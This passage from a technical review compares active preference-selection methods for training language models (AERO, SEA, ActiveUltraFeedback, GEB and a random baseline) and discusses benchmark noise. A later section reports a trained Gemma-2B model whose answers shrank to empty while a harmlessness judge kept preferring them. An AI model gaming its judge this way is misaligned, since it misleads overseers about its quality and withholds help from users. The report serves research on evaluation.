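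Both counts assume that the goal is to order every pair correctly and that there are no exact ties. By the same formula, ordering a pair with a margin of 0.01 would take about 10,000 labels, although a user given the worse response would lose almost nothing.

The researchers tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by training a linear reward model on features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while choosing the smallest margins started slowly and caught up. The greedy rule did well throughout and had the highest accuracy. Its reward model was also better at picking the best of eight answers when two larger reward models scored them, though some of the confidence intervals include zero. The researchers did not train a policy on the selected labels, so they leave open how much the better reward model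 would improve one.

### AERO: sending only disputed prompts to the oracle

AERO applies selection to the prompts in each training batch. Like SEA, it uses an ensemble of reward heads and updates the policy continually, but SEA decides at random which pairs skip the oracle. Each round of Singhal and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
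2. Each of 20 reward heads votes for its favourite response to each prompt, and the split in the votes gives the prompt's score.
3. An automatic threshold divides the prompts into a disputed group and an agreed group.
4. For each disputed prompt, SEA's rule for annotators picks two responses, and the oracle compares them.
5. For each agreed prompt, the ensemble finds the pair whose winner it is surest about and labels that pair itself, using the heads' average forecast.
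6. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the oracle's.

In both groups, a filter first removes pairs in which neither response looks clearly better. The last step keeps the ensemble from learning its own mistakes, but the policy still learns them.

The score in step 2 is the vote entropy,

$$\text{VE}(x) = -\sum_j v_j \log v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the share of heads that vote for response $j$. If all 20 heads choose the same response, the score is $-1 \times \log 1 = 0$. If ten choose one response, six another and four a third, it is

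$$-(0.5\log 0.5 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.2\log 0.2) = 1.03.$$

In a sample of training batches, the median score was about 0.41 and a tenth of prompts scored above roughly 1.04, so this second prompt would be among the most disputed.

Vote entropy ignores how much the choice matters. If half the heads prefer "Yes, I can do that" and half prefer "Sure, I can do that", the score is 0.69 and the prompt probably goes to the oracle, even though the heads may rate the two responses as equally good.

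The threshold comes from Otsu's method, which Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1979 for separating light and dark areas of an image. It tries every way of cutting the sorted scores in two and keeps the cut with the largest

$$w_0\, w_1\,(u_0 - u_1)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts in the two groups and $u_0$ and $u_1$ their average scores. For scores of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, cutting in the middle gives 0.160. Moving the cut one place left gives 0.109, and one place right gives 0.117, so the last three prompts go to the oracle. Because the method compares scores only with others in the same batch, it would divide a batch even if the heads disagreed very little about any prompt. In practice it marked between 19% and 66% of each batch for the oracle.

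The filter averages the entropy of each head's own forecast and removes pairs whose average is above 0.6. A single head's entropy exceeds 0.6 when its forecast is between 29% and 71%. In the earlier three-head example, the heads gave the in-character reply an 88%, 12% and 45% chance of beating the plain "Yes". The average entropy is 0.47, so the filter keeps the pair. For the two near-identical answers, every head forecasts 50%, so the average is 0.69 and the filter removes the pair.

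A head that has learned nothing may also predict 50%, so the filter can wrongly treat that prediction as a tie. AERO therefore sends every prompt to the oracle for the first eight rounds, which gives the ensemble 1,024 labels to start from.

The heads can agree on a wrong label. In one audit, Singhal and colleagues checked the ensemble's labels for 6,381 pairs against the oracle. The oracle agreed with 76.4% of them, even though the ensemble had labelled only the pair it was most confident about for each prompt.

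The researchers tested AERO's parts on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with UltraFeedback prompts. They measured the win rate against the starting model, with the training oracle as judge.

| Change to AERO | Effect |
|---|---|
| No filter for ambiguous pairs | Much the same, slightly worse in the second half of training |
| One random head labels the agreed prompts, instead of the average | Level at first, worse from about the middle of training |
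| Agreed prompts go to the oracle if the ensemble's best pair is still doubtful | Slightly worse, with about 38,000 labels instead of 27,000 |
| A fixed 46% of prompts go to the oracle | Nearly the same final win rate |

The second result goes against Liu and colleagues' reason for using single heads in SEA, which was to preserve the ensemble's disagreements when training the policy. Preserving them may matter less in AERO because the ensemble labels only prompts on which its heads mostly agree.

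The fixed share in the fourth test, 46%, was the average share that Otsu's method had chosen. The automatic threshold compares less favourably with other fixed shares.

| Share sent to the oracle | Labels after 500 rounds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, fixed | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25%, fixed | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| About 46%, by Otsu's method | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65%, fixed | 39,800 | 66.8% |

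Labelling the most disputed 15% of prompts worked at least as well as Otsu's method and used fewer than 40% as many labels. Each fixed share had only one run, so the order of the win rates means little, but fourfold differences in the number of labels clearly had little effect. Otsu's method finds the most distinct division between high and low scores, and there is no reason that division should make the best use of a label budget. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the method because it needs no tuning. It chose a share of 32% on a summarisation task, whereas a developer using a fixed share would have to search for a good one whenever the model or dataset changed.

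### A dataset built for reuse

The methods above collect labels for one model as it trains, whereas ActiveUltraFeedback uses acquisition rules to build a preference dataset that other developers can use for training. It collects one comparison for every prompt, so it saves labels by choosing better response pairs. Melikidze and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work.

To make the answers more varied, each of the 30 models in the pool follows a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest. The judge scores the two selected answers on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback, and the one with the higher average score becomes the preferred answer.

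DeltaUCB, one of the two rules that the researchers designed, picks the pair with the largest

$$\sigma\big((r_1 + k s_1) - (r_2 - k s_2)\big),$$

where $r_j$ is the ensemble's estimate of answer $j$'s reward, $s_j$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $k$ sets how optimistic the rule is. With $k = 1$, an answer scored 2 ± 0.5 could beat one scored 0 ± 1 with a probability of up to 97%. An answer about which little is known can therefore enter a comparison because it might be very good or very bad. As the ensemble learns more, the rule increasingly chooses pairs whose estimated rewards really are far apart.

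UltraFeedback's original pairs are a baseline for DeltaUCB because they use the same prompts. Training on them raised the policy's average score by 3.7 points and the reward model's by 29.5, while DeltaUCB's pairs raised them by 12.0 and 33.9. The policy needed no more than a sixth of DeltaUCB's pairs to outscore one trained on the original dataset. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full original set.

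The researchers repeated the test on three other collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts. Their two rules gave better policies than the original pairs on all three. The original pairs remained better for training reward models on two of them, both of which included data curated for that purpose.

These reductions apply only to labels. The pool still generates 30 answers for each of about 60,000 prompts, some 1.8 million in total, and the judge compares two per prompt. In the experiments, the researchers generated and scored all the answers in advance so that they could test many rules with little extra work. The label counts therefore show how many labels the pipeline would need in use, rather than how many answers were scored in the experiments.

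Reuse also assumes that the same pairs suit different models, and an experiment in *ActiveDPO* casts doubt on this. The paper fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. Melikidze and colleagues tested their datasets with several losses and prompt collections, but every policy started from the same supervised Tulu 3 model.

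## How the methods compare under the same conditions

Almost every paper that introduces an active method reports that the method scores higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0. Ranking the methods by those scores would be unreliable, because DPO's score differs between papers by more than the new methods improve on it.

| Paper's method | Starting model | DPO in that paper | The new method |
|---|---|---|---|
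| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.17 | 34.67 |
| AERO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.47 | 44.39 |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 27.33 | 29.35 |
| DEPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 36.14 | 41.56 |
| GEB | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 25.72 | 24.90 to 28.27 |

The last three methods appear to start from the same supervised checkpoint, but the scores reported for three rounds of DPO from it differ by more than ten points. If the table were read as a ranking, plain DPO from the DEPO paper would place well above both XPO and GEB.

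The papers differ in their prompts, the number of responses per prompt, the learning rate and the model that labels the training pairs. SELM used the small ranking model PairRM for labelling, while AERO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The test also differs, because the version of GPT-4 Turbo that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses by default is no longer available and Singhal and colleagues used a later one as the judge. In their set-up, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 29.71 before any further training, compared with 22.92 in the SELM paper.

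Subtracting the starting score doesn't make results from different papers comparable, because researchers also adapt and tune their rivals' methods. COPO scored 2.4 points above DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in its own paper and 1.6 points below it in Singhal and colleagues' comparison. Only experiments that run several methods in the same set-up give much evidence of how they rank, and even then the differences have to be larger than the noise.

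### How much of a gain could be noise

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are a sample of the things people might ask. According to *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the project that assembled them, 252 come from the Self-Instruct test set, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. A different 805 instructions of the same kinds would give a somewhat different win rate. If each instruction produces a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ is

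$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{805}}.$$

The simple formula gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points at a win rate of 25% and 1.7 points at 35%. The judge in AlpacaEval 2.0 gives probabilities instead of verdicts, which usually makes the error a little smaller, and length control also changes it. Published standard errors are still close to the formula's results. AlpacaEval's documentation lists 1.7 points for a model that wins 41.2% of comparisons, and *ConfPO* (2025) reports 1.5 to 1.7 points for models with raw win rates between 23% and 44%.

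A comparison of two models involves two such errors, which partly cancel because both models answer the same instructions, and an instruction that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, compared with about 2.3 points if the errors were independent.

The gains over iterative DPO reported earlier for SELM (1.5 and 2.1 points), XPO (2.0) and COPO on Llama (2.4) are therefore about 1 to 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least one standard error about a third of the time. The benchmark would need roughly 3,700 instructions for a true gain of 1.5 points to equal two standard errors.

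Repeating the training helps with the variation between runs of the same method, but not with the sampling error, because every run is tested on the same 805 instructions. So an error bar computed over three training runs can be much narrower than the real uncertainty about which method writes better answers.

Some errors would remain with any number of instructions. Even with length control, the win rate is still quite sensitive to style. Claude 2.1 scored 18.2% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 30.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible, a larger difference than any exploration bonus has produced. The benchmark's ranking of 38 different chat models has a 0.98 correlation with human votes, but that doesn't show it can make the much finer distinction between two versions of one model that differ by a term in the loss.

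### Exploration bonuses in a single training loop

Li and colleagues ran DPO, SELM, XPO, VPO and their own GEB through the same three rounds, changing only the loss. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, labelled the pairs. They tested each trained model by sampling 64 responses to each held-out UltraFeedback prompt and measuring how often these beat the untrained model's. They repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times. All the figures below come from runs with the usual KL penalty, and the ± values are standard deviations between runs.

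| Loss | Llama-3-8B-SFT | Llama, five runs | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.11 | 72.89 ± 0.86 | 78.42 | 77.49 ± 1.32 |
| SELM | 74.19 | – | 77.56 | – |
| XPO | 72.40 | – | 79.71 | – |
| VPO | 71.61 | – | 78.57 | – |
| GEB, $u = 2-\pi$ | 74.34 | 73.90 ± 1.10 | 81.00 | 80.60 ± 0.96 |
| GEB, $u = 1/\pi$ | 74.76 | 74.36 ± 0.92 | 80.00 | 79.69 ± 1.10 |
| GEB, arctanh version | 74.98 | 74.55 ± 1.02 | 79.71 | 79.60 ± 1.01 |

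SELM scored above DPO on Llama and below it on Mistral, while XPO did the reverse. VPO scored below DPO on Llama and matched it on Mistral. None of these six differences exceeds 1.5 points. Scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about one point, so two runs of the same method would often differ by that much, and Li and colleagues ran each of these three older methods only once.

Comparing SELM with XPO also helps gauge the noise in these results. Li and colleagues treat the two methods' bonuses as the same term, yet SELM scored 1.8 points higher than XPO on Llama and 2.2 points lower on Mistral. The two may have used different reference policies, but random variation would explain the reversal just as well.

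The evidence for GEB is stronger. All three versions beat DPO on both models. In the repeated runs, they led by 1.0 to 1.7 points on Llama and 2.1 to 3.1 on Mistral, and five of the six differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. They also beat DPO on both models when Li and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with the Hellinger distance or forward KL, though with forward KL they never led by more than 1.7 points.

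Tuning could account for some of GEB's lead. Li and colleagues tried five bonus weights between $10^{-8}$ and 1 and reported the best result, and they mention no separate set of prompts for choosing the weight. DPO has no such weight. Even if the bonus had no effect, the best of five runs would beat the average run by about 1.2 points if scores had a standard deviation of one point. The repeated runs partly address this concern, because an advantage due to luck should disappear when the runs are repeated. GEB's lead shrank by only about 0.2 points on Llama and grew on Mistral.

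It is less clear whether exploration produces GEB's lead. GEB applies its bonus only to rejected responses, and this restriction could help even without exploration. In another test on Mistral, Li and colleagues applied the bonus to all responses, which is closer to the theory. The three win rates fell to between 79.56 and 79.78, reducing the lead over DPO from 1.3–2.6 points to about 1.2. When the bonus was applied to all responses with the Hellinger distance, the $1/\pi$ version fell slightly below DPO.

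Results were more mixed on AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside benchmark. Llama scored 25.72 with DPO and 28.27, 26.10 and 24.90 with the three versions of GEB, in the order of the table. Only the arctanh version, which had the highest win rate on UltraFeedback prompts, scored below DPO. Li and colleagues did not report AlpacaEval scores for SELM, XPO or VPO, so the study compares all the bonuses only on prompts like those in training, probably with the training oracle as the judge.

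### Online methods with different label counts

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with passive online DPO, the ensemble method SEA and the count-bonus method COPO on the same UltraFeedback prompts. Every method processed 128 prompts per round, for 300 rounds with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 500 with the two smaller models. AERO and SEA skip the oracle on some prompts, so they finished with fewer labels. The table gives final length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with standard errors over three runs where available.

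| Method | Candidates per prompt | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (labels) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (labels) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 29.71 | 10.14 | 8.06 |
| Online DPO | 2 | 40.47 (38,400) | 12.85 (64,000) | 8.81 (64,000) |
| COPO, adapted | 3 | 38.85 (38,400) | 12.50 ± 0.41 (64,000) | 11.09 ± 0.46 (64,000) |
| SEA | 20 | 44.36 (27,300) | 14.23 ± 0.21 (45,300) | 11.54 ± 0.50 (45,300) |
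| AERO | 20 | 44.39 (18,300) | 15.32 ± 0.38 (31,500) | 11.71 ± 0.43 (27,300) |

On the largest model, AERO and SEA both finished about four points above online DPO. AERO used fewer than half as many labels as online DPO and two thirds as many as SEA. At an intermediate checkpoint, after 100 rounds and 6,600 labels, AERO had already scored 40.60, about the same as online DPO with 38,400 labels. However, each result comes from a single run, and a four-point difference is only about two and a half standard errors under the rough estimate above.

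AERO used fewer labels than SEA, and the two methods finished with almost the same quality on both Llama models. At 18,300 labels each, AERO scored 44.39 and SEA 42.07, but AERO had by then trained for 300 rounds and SEA for 200. On Qwen, AERO finished about one point ahead with 30% fewer labels. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, Singhal and colleagues decline to name a winner among the three active methods. Online DPO's final score there is low partly because it dropped late in training, from 10.16 at the previous checkpoint.

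The COPO row is weak evidence about the published method because it reports results for an adapted version. The original ranks one new response together with two stored ones, while the adapted version compares only responses from the current policy. Singhal and colleagues also trained its counting network once, on 5,000 responses from the starting model, and then froze it because this worked slightly better than updating it. The frozen network doesn't track what the model has tried since then, although the counts were meant to do this.

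Singhal and colleagues also tested the final 8-billion-parameter models on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. After adjustment for length and formatting, the untrained model scored 17.0, online DPO 17.7, AERO 17.2, SEA 15.8 and COPO 15.1, each with a margin of error of one to two points. A rise of almost 15 points on AlpacaEval came with little change on Arena-Hard. The two benchmarks favour different things, and these models may be too weak for Arena-Hard's difficult prompts to separate them. But the result makes it hard to read the AlpacaEval gains, from passive or active methods, as a general improvement in following instructions.

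### Twenty candidates against two

AERO and SEA generated 20 responses to each prompt, COPO three and online DPO two. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best and worst of 20 responses lie 3.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random ones. The experiments with ActiveUltraFeedback showed that DPO benefits from pairs with a clear contrast, so pool size could explain part of the lead over online DPO, apart from any effect of uncertainty estimates.

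Giving online DPO 20 candidates would not test this, because two responses drawn at random from a pool of 20 are no different from two ordinary samples. The pool is useful only when a reward model can search it, as the ensembles in AERO and SEA can. This search matters a great deal in AERO. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the ensemble labelled 55% of the training pairs itself, and for each of those prompts it chose the pair whose winner it predicted with the most confidence.

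A fair control would combine 20 candidates with a single reward model. The oracle would label random pairs, the reward model would learn from those labels, and the policy would train on the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The online arm of the Google DeepMind experiment is roughly like this, but Singhal and colleagues don't include such a control. Their comparison with online DPO therefore measures the combined effect of generating more responses, learning a reward model and choosing which pairs to label. Their comparison with SEA doesn't have this problem, because both methods use 20 candidates and 20 reward heads.

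The larger pool also requires more computation. Over three runs with the smallest Llama, AERO generated 3.84 million responses and used about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 384,000 responses and 67 GPU-hours for online DPO, though AERO needed 110,000 fewer labels. At equal computing time, AERO started behind online DPO and overtook it after about 12 GPU-hours per run, as judged by the training oracle.

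Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on whether people or a model supplies the labels. AlpacaEval's documentation lists 1,000 comparisons at $300 for crowd workers and $5.50 for one of its GPT-4 Turbo judges. At those prices, 110,000 labels cost about $33,000 from people and $600 from the model. The extra 93 GPU-hours cost little compared with $33,000, but could cost a substantial fraction of $600.

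### Random selection as the baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the least favourable evidence for active selection. It compares two versions of online DPO that use the same prompts, starting model, number of labels and number of updates, and differ only in how they choose the pairs to label. One version chooses at random, while the other uses Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule, which picks the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest implicit-reward margin.

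The comparison covered harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, the last with 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B, plus Qwen2.5-7B for the runs with GPT-5 judges on UltraFeedback. The judges included an old, weak reward model built on DeBERTa, Skywork-Reward-V2, the safety-trained Beaver-7B and three sizes of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues measured the win rate against the starting model and the change in average accuracy on standard tests of common sense and science knowledge. The table shows nine of their 27 combinations, with standard deviations over three runs.

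| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.5 | +0.31 | −0.04 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
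| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 ± 22.4 | 61.5 ± 7.0 | −9.44 | −9.50 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 ± 2.7 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 ± 1.3 | 96.7 ± 1.4 | −5.33 | −2.07 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 ± 32.3 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |

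Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit, but with GPT-5 judges on UltraFeedback, it did 4 to 7 points worse than random selection. In that setting, the actively trained models did little or no better than the model they started from.

They suggest that modern pretrained models already know most of what they need, so preference training mainly adjusts style, which almost any sample of the model's own responses can teach. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it because it never varies how much a model knows while holding the rest constant. A simpler possibility is that this rule chooses poor pairs.

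### Win rates that rise while the model gets worse

Oh and colleagues also tested accuracy and found a problem that the win rates didn't show. On harmlessness with the DeBERTa judge, Qwen3-1.7B won 97.9% of comparisons after random selection, while its accuracy fell by more than five points. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the model's answers to 16 test prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters until all were empty by step 500. The judge still preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time, since an empty answer is harmless.

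Active selection looks most useful for Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With the Beaver and DeBERTa judges, accuracy fell by about 10 and 12 points on average under random selection and hardly changed under active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may reduce the variation between runs in fragile settings, even if it rarely improves the win rate.

This exception rests on very few runs. For Gemma with Beaver, the standard deviation of the accuracy change was 15.9 points. One run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing would give that mean and spread. The protection does not extend to the instruction-following task, UltraFeedback, where average accuracy fell by more than nine points in three of the nine combinations under random selection and three of the nine under active selection. For Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa, accuracy collapsed only under active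 selection.

### How far the negative result reaches

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, with 181 seconds per cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model compared with 9, because it generates and scores a larger pool. This ratio applies when the judge is a fast model. Crowd workers took about 37 seconds per comparison in AlpacaEval's records, so one person would need about 39 minutes to label a batch of 64, and the three extra minutes of computing would lengthen the cycle by only 7%. That delay would be a minor drawback if the actively chosen labels were more useful.

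Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one acquisition rule, on models of at most 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues' experiments and *ActiveDPO* had already cast doubt on that rule, so its failure is weak evidence against methods that use a separate ensemble to estimate how much uncertainty remains after the labels collected so far.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with a version that chose prompts for the oracle at random instead of by AERO's measure of disagreement. Both versions sent prompts to the oracle at the same average rate, and everything else was the same. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, AERO had the higher average win rate at every label count the two versions shared, and it was ahead over the whole range in each of three paired runs. If the choice of prompts made no difference, AERO would be ahead in all three runs by luck one time in eight. The oracle used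 in training also judged the results, and the researchers did not repeat the control on the larger models or with AlpacaEval.

The control also tests something slightly different from Oh and colleagues' experiment. Random routing wastes some labels on easy prompts and leaves AERO's ensemble to label disputed ones, where it is more likely to be wrong. AERO's lead could therefore come from requesting more useful labels, from keeping bad labels out of training, or from both. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, pairs the rule didn't select went unused, so only the first benefit was possible.
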